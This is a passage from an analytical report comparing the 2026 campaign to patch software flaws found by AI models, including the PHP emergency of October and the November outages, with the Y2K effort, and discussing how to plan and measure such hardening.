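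If the head start that Glasswing gave defenders ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, it lasted nine weeks. That model was of the same class as Glasswing's, though its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Attackers may have caught up earlier with another company's model, or later if the safeguards slowed them. Either way, the head start was short compared with the time repairs took. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic could confirm patches for only 97 of the flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects, and users still had to install those patches.

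### Programmes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own programme for open-source maintainers on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company works with the security firm Trail of Bits, and engineers review the AI's findings so that maintainers do not have to sort through raw reports. ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative* reports that each project begins with a conversation about what its maintainers need, such as help confirming flaws, writing patches or improving how they build and test their software. The first projects included curl, Python and Go.

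The review matters because false reports waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, although Anthropic put its overall rate of genuine findings at 94.2%. Curl is only one project, and a strict one, and a rejected report can still describe a real bug that is not a security flaw. Even so, maintainers have to examine all 34 reports to find the 15 that describe vulnerabilities.

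Britain's Bug Busters training is the nearest Y2K counterpart to OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Bug Busters reached tens of thousands of people, whereas Patch the Planet lends experts to a small number of projects. The small number matters less than it would have in 1999, because a repair to Python can protect everyone who installs it, whereas a repair to a payroll program then helped one firm.

Google has its own AI agents for this work, Big Sleep to look for flaws and CodeMender to write fixes. In October 2025 Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That is far fewer than the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's figures, but Google's figure counts finished fixes.

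### What governments have done

In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. A warning can reach everyone at little cost, but the centre cannot make a private company act on it. Action 2000, Britain's Y2K agency, could not force companies to act either, but it had more leverage because it threatened to name organisations that fell behind.

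On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to the law firm McDonald Hopkins, which quotes the order, the clearinghouse is to stop groups from duplicating each other's searches, find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which patches should come first, and help distribute them. It must work in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The order also prohibits mandatory licensing of AI, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

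The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it would coordinate patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". The White House said Gold Eagle was already collecting vulnerability information from several industries and coordinating efforts to confirm it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), but this does not show how many systems became safer.

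Experts thought the government's promises were overblown, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026). They still expected Gold Eagle to help organisations choose what to patch first. That alone would be useful, since no hospital can study every new vulnerability.

John Koskinen's Y2K Council could not give orders to private companies either, but it persuaded industries to publish their progress. Gold Eagle would find this harder to copy. Industries that admitted they were behind in 1999 risked embarrassment, but an industry that reports today that 60% of its systems have a particular unfixed flaw also tells attackers where to look.

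The US government does have power over its own agencies, and in 2021 CISA ordered the civilian ones to fix every flaw in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already use, normally within two weeks for recent ones. OMB's Y2K deadline of March 1999 fell nine months before the danger, whereas CISA sets a deadline for a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. The order does not bind private companies, though they can consult the same catalogue.

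The newest effort is the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement on the move, dated 2 December. The Record reported that week that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The switch is more like Y2K than most of the defence against AI hacking is, because an organisation can list where it uses the old encryption and replace it one place at a time.

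### Ten weeks of secrecy over PHP

In October, many of these people responded to the same emergency, caused by two flaws in the programming language PHP. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, had arranged the language's first outside security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a developer noticed that PHP might mishandle its data when it ran out of memory.

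If a request to a website reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who timed this well could run their own code on the server without logging in. In the second, similar flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request might then use it. Both flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request.

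In 2024 nobody knew how to turn the memory problem into an attack, and every proposed repair had a drawback. One might stop existing websites from working, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and some required changes to many third-party add-ons. PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has called this delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions. Y2K teams also had only imperfect repairs, but their deadline forced them to choose.

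The Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says later reports made the danger clear. Calif, a security firm working under Patch the Planet, began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the memory problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack on 24 August. Everyone working on security at the Foundation made the repair their top priority, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

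In its October post *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI says it led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the repair and release. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections in advance. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the coalition also brought in CISA, the White House and other governments.

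By mid-October several groups had independently found at least part of the problem. One of them, Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, rediscovered the flaw on the night of Friday 16 October after a hint from one of the original researchers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says in an account quoted by Mowshowitz that staff had given an AI model little more than an instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details on Saturday 17 October and helped test the fixes. Amazon later reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw as early as that day.

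### The embargo breaks

The Foundation planned to release the patch on Thursday 22 October. At around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The developers were still packaging the fix and could not release it immediately, so they brought the release forward to 14:00 on Wednesday and told the public to prepare for two critical flaws. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, which revealed more details and kept circulating after the firm deleted it, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

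Early on Wednesday, more than six hours before the planned release, Chainguard broke the embargo by publishing software that contained the fix. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while all other PHP users were still waiting for it. Lorenc apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress.

Whether Chainguard's decision was defensible depends on whether attackers already had a working exploit. If they did, waiting would have left Chainguard's customers exposed for several hours to keep a secret that attackers already knew. Amazon's report supports the view that they did, and Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) cites experts who said that working exploits existed. But the Foundation checked several attack programs that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. On Wednesday Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr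 said he was seeing attempts, many with tools people had written with AI, but "nobody has been successful to date", as Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*.

With the evidence so mixed, Chainguard probably reduced the risk to its own customers and increased it for everyone else.

PHP released the patch at 13:40 UTC, according to the European Union's cybersecurity agency. By then companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline to wait for it. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and government sites in Europe went offline. Cloudflare began filtering out attacks at 3:02, so the websites it protected had some defence for more than ten hours before the patch came out.

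According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit, since Calif and OpenAI reported the problem more than nine weeks before the first attack that Amazon saw. Security professionals gave the name "Black October" to a run of incidents that month, though Scribner wrote that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm.

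### What followed

The patch covered only PHP 8.2 and later, but Wiz found at least one of the flaws in every version from the past decade. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A scan by VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them (15%) showed a version that the PHP project no longer supports. This share does not necessarily conflict with Talos's estimate, because many servers hide their version and not all of these addresses are confirmed to be vulnerable.

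An owner with enough skill can repair an old version of software without help from the project that maintains it. The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, went offline after it saw attacks. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for its older PHP versions, tested them with simulated attacks by AI models on their own computers, and brought the site back online within a day. A small charity with no technical staff could hardly have done this, even with the same models.

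Two days after the October release, someone publicly disclosed another PHP flaw that let attackers run code. PHP's developers did not announce a release to fix it until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day's release fixed seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of them existed because an October fix had been incomplete, despite ten weeks of work by some of the best-equipped security teams in the world.

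This makes Anthropic's next plan look demanding. According to EconoTimes, the company will introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. Finders usually keep a flaw secret only until such a period ends, which puts pressure on maintainers whom nobody can order to act. But PHP took 71 days to patch the memory flaw. Under a strict 30-day limit, the finders could have published it on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch. A limit without exceptions would put users of the software that is hardest to fix at risk.

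OpenAI drew a plan from the experience, which Zorz describes in five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install the patch.

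Maintainers would decide who hears early, based on whom an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of organisations told. To use invented numbers, if each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be 18% after telling ten of them and 64% after telling 50. In the PHP case, both Calif and Chainguard were insiders whom the others had trusted.

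Secrecy may also offer less protection than it used to. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to patch and release faster (his article is summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Writing for the software company Red Hat, Emily Fox replies in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that speed cannot replace a process built on people and trust. PHP's experience gives both some support. Chainguard found the flaw in one night from a hint, which supports Madhavapeddy. But the flaw apparently stayed secret for more than nine weeks after the first private report, and the developers needed all of that time. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), Tom Krazit judged the process a model in some ways until it broke down at the end.

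### Who has access and staff

A week before the PHP emergency, Alexandre Daubois wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that a small group of volunteers and contractors was handling the language's security with limited time. He asked businesses for money. The Foundation had hired him in July and another developer in September. Between July and the October release, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

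Bank of America, by contrast, had the 1,000 contractors that Hendrix and Faler reported. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the bank probably has far more software to patch than PHP's developers have to write. But a single repair to PHP protects many organisations, and an extra developer there could easily do more good than an extra contractor at the bank. A bank that depends on shared software would have reason to pay for developers of that software as well as its own contractors.

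Volunteers also deliver the patches. On 20 October the Foundation urged users of one popular volunteer-run source of PHP packages to switch to another, because it expected the first to have no update on release day. The volunteer who ran it managed to prepare one anyway. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that another volunteer, Ondřej Surý, also prepared packages after the release moved forward. If either volunteer had been ill or travelling, their users would have waited longer for a fix that already existed.

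Small hospitals and water utilities are less likely to get direct help. Anthropic offers models with fewer safeguards to vetted security teams, which helps only organisations that have such a team. OpenAI's rules for early notice also favour large organisations, because they protect more people and can more easily show that they keep secrets. This is a reasonable way to limit leaks, and a small hospital can benefit indirectly if a company like Cloudflare protects its website. That protection does not extend to machines on site that only the hospital can update. Glasswing's expansion into water and health care reaches some of these organisations, but its 150 new members, spread over all its sectors, can include only a tiny fraction of the world's hospitals and utilities.

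Poorer countries get even less help. The International Y2K Cooperation Center advised more than 170 countries, while Glasswing's expansion reached organisations in just over 15. Unlike the Center, an AI company that shares a powerful hacking tool or an unpatched flaw has to decide whom to trust, and it will find a large bank in New York easier to trust than a ministry it has never worked with. That reason for leaving countries out disappears once a patch is public. They could then receive the kind of help the Center gave in 1999, with instructions, tested fixes and someone to call.

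## How should a hardening campaign be planned?

Even with instructions, tested fixes and someone to call, a hospital still has to decide what to repair first, how fast, and what to do with machines that nobody can repair. A government has to make the same choices for a whole country. Unlike Y2K planners, people preparing for AI hacking also have to choose a deadline.

### Choosing a deadline

A government can set a deadline without knowing when a threat will arrive. Several have done so for the move to quantum-resistant encryption, though nobody can say when a quantum computer will break the encryption in common use. In May 2022 President Joe Biden set a national goal of removing as much of that risk as feasible by 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a timetable for organisations to find their affected systems by 2028, move the most important by 2031 and finish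 by 2035. The earlier dates are useful because an organisation with no inventory of those systems in 2028 is plainly late but still has seven years to catch up.

An official deadline can turn out to be too late, and in early December 2026 US officials were already urging a faster switch. An organisation that has already listed where it uses encryption can bring its schedule forward, while one that planned to begin in 2031 has to start from nothing. Attackers can also copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they are able to, so data that must stay secret for decades needs protection well before the official deadline.

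A mandated deadline suits hardening tasks that can be finished, such as replacing old encryption, completing an inventory or taking unsupported machines off the internet. It makes little sense for ridding all software of flaws.

A planner could instead tie the deadline to the release of a capable AI model. An AI company might give 90 days' notice, and operators of critical systems would finish their most urgent repairs in that time. This deadline would follow the danger more closely than a date chosen years ahead. But the company would control the date, and a rival's model might give attackers the same ability sooner. The notice might also be too short, as Project Glasswing's nine-week head start was for most maintainers. A planned release is more useful as a signal to speed up repairs than as the only deadline.

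A standing limit on the time to install a patch, such as CISA's usual two weeks for civilian federal agencies, needs no date. Regulators have given banks less consistent instructions. In May the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to make fixes faster, while US regulators set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

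Even a strict deadline for patching leaves systems exposed. *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* (Lee, 2026) cites an FBI warning that attackers using an AI system called ARTEX had gone from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites the writer Nicole Perlroth's figure that attackers now exploit a new flaw seven days before the fix, on average. This average presumably covers only the minority of flaws that are ever exploited. For those flaws, an organisation could install every patch within an hour of its release and still be too late, so it also needs barriers that limit what an intruder can reach.

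The three kinds of deadline work best together: fixed dates for jobs that end, a standing time limit for installing patches, and a shorter limit when a much more capable model is about to appear. An organisation can meet either patching limit only if it has enough people to test the patches.

### What to fix first

A hypothetical hospital group has 4,000 connected devices. Its inventory shows that 2,800 update themselves, 900 need testing before staff install a patch, and 300 no longer receive patches. Staff can test 60 devices a week, so the 900 take 15 weeks. Only 120 of the 900 face the internet, so staff can finish those in the first two weeks if they test them first.

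| Devices | Number | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update themselves | 2,800 | Check that the update arrived | Days |
| Need testing and face the internet | 120 | Test and patch first | 2 weeks |
| Need testing but do not face the internet | 780 | Test and patch next | 13 more weeks |
| No longer receive patches | 300 | Isolate or replace | Depends on money |

If staff tested the 900 devices in random order, an internet-facing device would wait seven and a half weeks on average. Testing the internet-facing devices first cuts their average wait to one week and adds only one week to the average wait for the other 780. The group gets most of this benefit from knowing which 120 devices face the internet. In Matthews (2026), *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*, former FBI cyber official Cynthia Kaiser says that in many attacks attributed to Iranian actors, the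 intruders "just walked in from the Internet", which is a reason to test these devices first.

A hardening plan should weigh potential damage as well as exposure. An intruder who reaches a drug pump can do far more harm than one who reaches a lobby screen, even if only the screen faces the internet. Y2K teams ranked systems by likely damage and expected date of failure. A hospital can keep the first criterion and replace the second with how easily an attacker could reach each device, including from another machine inside the building.

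The 15-week estimate also depends on no new patches arriving. If patches mean that the 120 exposed devices must be retested every month, staff who can do about 260 tests a month have 140 left for the other 780 devices, which then take five and a half months instead of three. The group could save time by testing one device of each model. Y2K crews learned that devices of the same model can differ inside, so staff should first check that the software versions match.

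The 300 devices without patches need to be isolated or replaced instead. Suppose isolating a device, by letting it communicate only with the few machines it needs, costs $2,000, and replacing it costs $40,000. Isolating all of them would cost $600,000, and replacing them all would cost $12 million. If 30 cannot work without outside connections, the group can replace those and isolate the rest for $1.74 million. But isolation can fail without anyone noticing, for instance when a technician reconnects a scanner to solve another problem, so staff have to keep checking it.

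Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, warns in the same article that organisations may no longer understand how the parts of their old systems interact. Disconnecting one device may therefore stop another from working. She counts anything more than five years old as legacy technology, which is too broad for deciding what to replace. A seven-year-old scanner that still gets patches is a smaller problem than a three-year-old one whose maker has gone out of business.

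### The outages of November 2026

American outages in November showed how much damage a change to an old system can do, although hurried security patches explain only some of them. Parekh counts seven outages between 12 and 17 November and reports that all the operators denied being hacked. The table lists the causes he reports, with the National Security Agency's wording taken from ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026).

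| Date | Operator | What happened | Cause the operator gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook and Teams failed for more than 24 hours | A bug during routine rerouting of user traffic |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all departures stopped for almost five hours | Work on a communications line set off a flood of network messages |
| 13 November | Workday, which makes office software | Its service went down | Not a hack |
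| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Slow transactions | A software bug in hardware on its own premises |
| 16 November | United Airlines | About 150 flights held | Equipment tied to the FAA's old network |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network went down | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services failed | An internal update |

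The accounts differ on some points. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) describes United's trouble as an outage of the company's own internal systems.

The FAA's failure affected the most travellers. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The FAA reported about 12,462 cancellations but did not attribute all of them to the ground stop.

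L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, had been replacing a copper connection with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the telecommunications provider had forced the change. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the FAA allowed such work in the daytime because it considered the risk low, and that crews had done similar jobs thousands of times without trouble.

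Those involved have given different accounts of the technical cause, which may overlap, but none involves a security patch. L3Harris (2026) said it had worked with its suppliers and the FAA to identify the problem, and blamed two incompatible types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made a device that L3Harris installed, replied that the device worked "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The head of the FAA told Congress that the trouble came from a new router on a flawed fibre line (AP, 2026, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). On 2 December Duffy added a router configuration error and inadequate monitoring (Airways Magazine, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*).

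The strongest evidence of hurried patching comes from the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patches for the October flaws in PHP had left some of the agency's systems unable to restart properly. The agency's classified communications network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

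Some evidence also points to patching as a cause of the banking outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA outage and the banking outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent bank glitches to security patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

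The Washington Sun, a news site, had already reported that bank chiefs and the NSA told Congress the same thing in private. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) rated two of the three claims it examined unproven and the third misleading. It noted that the story relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. The fact-check came out six days before Moynihan spoke. JPMorgan's explanation also doesn't rule out a patch as the cause, since patches can introduce software bugs.

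Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated". He could be right about their immediate causes even if pressure to patch quickly contributed to two or three of them. According to the operators' explanations, only the NSA's outage, of the seven, clearly resulted from an attempt to secure systems, though JPMorgan's perhaps did too. These explanations do not support the claim in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that most of the malfunctions seem to have come from such attempts.

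### Fast patches or tested patches

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said after his company's outage that a patch must be deployed as soon as it is available, because attackers are already exploiting the flaw, though he accepted that this would "create instability". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that there are so many updates that staff cannot always test each one fully. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the outages a failure of implementation. In his view, an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without showing what else the fix will break.

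An organisation can use rough numbers to weigh the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of a break-in while the patch is tested. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and a week of testing cuts that chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves an expected $15,000. If a break-in would cost $10 million, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.15%.

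| Invented device | Chance of a break-in that week | Expected cost of waiting | Expected saving from testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the internet, exploit in use | 1% | $100,000 | $15,000 | Patch now |
| Isolated | 0.01% | $1,000 | $15,000 | Test first |

The answer also depends on what the outage would cost. At $20 million, testing saves $300,000, so the owner should test first even on the exposed device. Taking the device off the internet during the test would be better still, if the service can do without it for a week.

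Organisations can also install a patch on a few machines first and keep a quick way to undo it. The trial catches common faults but may miss one that depends on an unusual combination of equipment. The FAA had completed thousands of jobs successfully without discovering the fault in Arkansas. Investigators found a similar problem in Amarillo, Texas, where crews had finished the same kind of work weeks earlier. The Defense Department made a comparable mistake before 2000, when it tested the parts of its satellite repair separately. Two of them were incompatible, and it lost the system at midnight.

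Lee proposes that federal agencies coordinate their updates where possible, so that two agencies that depend on each other don't restart at the same time. Similar planning could have helped the FAA with its own projects. In September GAO found that the agency was managing 11,389 project schedules for its modernisation programme, so crews could be working at the same site without anyone having planned the jobs together. However, the agencies updated last would stay exposed longest, and attackers who obtained the schedule would know which ones they were.

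### Freezes and contractors

A freeze on optional changes, like the one at Social Security before the rollover, makes new faults easier to trace and gives staff more time for essential tests. A complete freeze would be dangerous against hackers, because known flaws would stay unpatched until the freeze ended. It would be better to postpone new features and redesigns but keep installing security patches.

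Some required changes are not security patches. The FAA, for example, could not keep its copper line once the provider withdrew it. After the ground stop, the agency paused further installations of one make of router, and by 2 December Airways Magazine had found no announcement that they had resumed. A pause gives investigators time, but about 30% of the FAA's copper connections still need replacing, and the old equipment may fail in the meantime.

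An organisation that doesn't have enough staff for a hardening campaign will bring in outsiders. For Y2K, Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 of its own staff. Using outsiders was already a security concern then, and GAO criticised the FAA over their access to sensitive systems.

The risk is greater in a security campaign, because a contractor who installs patches also learns which flaws are still open. Attackers can also steal a contractor's password. Organisations can reduce the risk by giving each contractor access to only a few systems, ending that access when the job ends, and having an employee approve every change. These checks slow the work, so it makes sense for contractors to do the testing and permanent staff to handle the most sensitive systems.

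### Rules and liability

Most American critical infrastructure is privately owned, and the owners usually don't have to cooperate with the government. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber mainly recommends encouraging them to cooperate through partnerships, funding and joint exercises. He would also give CISA more authority over other government bodies in an emergency, because it is the national coordinator but lacks clear power to direct them. This emergency power would do little to get a private water utility to patch its pumps beforehand.

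A government could make patching compulsory. This would work best in sectors that are already inspected, such as banking. In other sectors, the government would first have to write standards and train inspectors, as it would have had to do for small chemical producers before 2000. A rule that punishes only late patches would also push organisations to skip tests. To avoid this, regulators could let organisations temporarily isolate a system instead of patching it, and require a written reason for each delay.

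Liability protection could encourage companies to warn one another, as Congress intended with its 1998 Y2K disclosure law. Since a public warning about a vulnerability also helps attackers, any new law would have to protect private warnings as well as public ones. Companies might also want protection from lawsuits over patches that break their customers' systems, because the risk of being sued may lead them to delay patches for more testing. Complete protection would give them less reason to test, so legislators could limit it to suppliers that release patches in stages and let customers undo them.

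### Paying for small organisations

Small hospitals, unlike large banks, will not manage to harden their software if every owner has to pay for its own work. Kaiser expects organisations with few resources to struggle to modernise, which could leave them vulnerable for years. Sharing work would help at little cost. For example, if 40 hospitals use the same pump with the same software, one can test the patch and share the results with the other 39.

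Faulhaber wants the federal government to prioritise free programmes for sharing information about threats. Budget cuts have led some of the sector centres formed around the time of Y2K to charge membership fees. He admits, citing the Congressional Research Service, that such programmes have had mixed results. A free warning is also little use to a clinic with nobody to act on it, so money for shared technicians might do more good.

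Lee argues that the maintainers of open-source software also need support. AI companies offer them free help, though he notes that one might accuse the companies of helping to cause the problem they are offering to fix. Voluntary help can begin quickly, but a company can withdraw it when its priorities change. A levy on AI companies would be steadier, although it would miss foreign developers of open-weight models. Large users of the software could pay too, but each has an incentive to let the others do so.

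Governments have trouble paying to replace their own old systems. A GAO director said in November that the federal government spends at least $100 billion a year on information technology, and that about 80% of it goes to running and maintaining existing systems. That leaves roughly $20 billion a year for everything new. Duffy is seeking $50 billion over several years for air traffic control alone. Replacing machines on that scale would probably take an emergency fund like the one for Y2K.

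### Working without computers

Payton suggests that every organisation ask how long it could operate safely if its most critical technology failed, and then rehearse its backup plan. The staff who stood by to run equipment by hand over the Y2K rollover knew the date in advance. An AI-enabled attack could come on any day, and no hospital can keep extra nurses on standby all year, so its ordinary staff have to know the manual routine.

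A rehearsal can also show how much work staff can do by hand. If a ward can safely treat only 40% of its usual patients using paper records, its managers need to decide beforehand which appointments to postpone and where to send emergencies. Sometimes the safest fallback is to suspend the service, as the FAA did when it grounded aircraft.

For a national emergency, Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where officials from CISA, the military, the Energy Department and the states can work together, because an attack might disrupt their digital communications. The Y2K command centre had a similar purpose but closed within months. A permanent centre would need regular work to justify its cost. Faulhaber would build on a partnership that CISA already runs.

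He also wants more companies to join CISA's national exercise, held every two years. At the rates the UK AI Security Institute has estimated, AI's hacking abilities double three to five times between exercises, so a plan rehearsed that rarely would soon be out of date.

### What to tell the public

President Trump told Americans to "relax" about the November outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave "98 percent certainty" that they were not a cyberattack, as quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. He also expected more outages as organisations put new technology on old systems. An estimate and a warning are more useful for planning than reassurance, although Mullin did not explain how he reached 98%.

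The NSA spoke of routine maintenance on the same day that Clayton blamed PHP patches. Both descriptions may be accurate, but "routine maintenance" is vaguer and invites suspicion once people hear about the patches. Tangermann's headline errs in the opposite direction, because readers could easily think an AI system had brought down the banks.

Private forecasts are much more pessimistic than most official statements. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, and all of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater says it manages money assuming a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. Some of these people sell security services or consulting, so they benefit from alarm. But if officials expect the same and don't say so, people will trust them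 less after the first serious attack.

Officials worry that frank warnings could cause panic. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem credited Alan Greenspan's public assessments of Y2K with preventing companies from stockpiling goods and investors from leaving American markets. Nobody can check how much stockpiling would have happened without them. Greenspan could point to evidence that businesses were ready, whereas officials today have less good news. They can still say which services failed, what they have ruled out, when they will report again, and what people should do, such as keeping a few days' medicine and some cash. They should not name organisations with open flaws until those organisations have fixed them.

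### When to stop

The Senate committee closed on a date set by its charter. A fixed end date keeps a temporary body from looking for reasons to continue, but some repairs were still unfinished when the committee closed. Its final report warned that organisations still had to replace temporary patches with permanent fixes and might have to return to less important systems they had postponed.

Steinhauer hopes that discoveries and patches will follow a bell curve and slow down once people have fixed the underlying problems. But Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos, expects more flaws in 2027 than in 2026. A campaign that waited for discoveries to stop might never end, and would eventually spend more on each repair than the repair was worth, as the Y2K campaign may have done in its later stages.

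A more practical rule is to end the emergency effort when permanent staff can keep up with new patches. Suppose the hospital group hires contractors, doubles its testing from 60 to 120 devices a week, and finishes the 900 in seven and a half weeks. If new patches then require 50 tests a week, its own staff can handle them and the contractors can leave. If they require 70, the group needs more permanent staff, because it would otherwise need the contractors indefinitely.

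Managers should watch the load for several months before they let the extra testers go, since Microsoft's lull in August came just before a record September. They also need a rule for when to bring the testers back. When a much better model appears, the group or its suppliers could use it to search a sample of software that an older model has already checked. If the search finds many serious new flaws, the managers should bring the testers back before the patches arrive.

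## How could anyone tell whether hardening worked?

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs averted harm, partly because planners in the 1990s did not record the evidence that could have settled the dispute. Planners can still collect such evidence about hardening against AI hacking, but they have to decide how to collect it before the results come in.

### What Y2K planners did not record

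Test crews found many date faults, but nobody graded them all by the harm they would have caused. A simple scale would have been enough, from a wrong date on a printout, to a delay staff could work around, to a lost service or a danger to life. Engineers could have graded each fault when they found it, before anyone knew how quiet January 2000 would be. Quiggin and Thomas could then have argued about how many faults were serious instead of about a list of striking cases.

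Readiness measures were not comparable either. American agencies counted systems, power companies reported the percentage of work they had finished, and British assessors used colours. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that people knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were. Without that information, nobody could tell which countries had really left their systems unrepaired.

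The most useful missing evidence was what happened to unrepaired systems. Medicare came closest to having it. According to GAO, officials traced most of the misdated claims from 872 senders to providers that had not upgraded, but nobody reported how many other providers had also not upgraded and had no trouble. The failure rate among providers that had not upgraded could have been over half if there were 1,000 of them, or under 1% if there were 100,000. A planner could have followed a few hundred systems that their owners had decided not to repair and whose failure would do no harm, and recorded what each one did.

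### Patches issued and patches installed

The number of patches issued shows how much repair work software makers are finishing, but it is a misleading measure of progress because it also rises when people find more flaws. A record month can mean that makers are catching up or falling behind.

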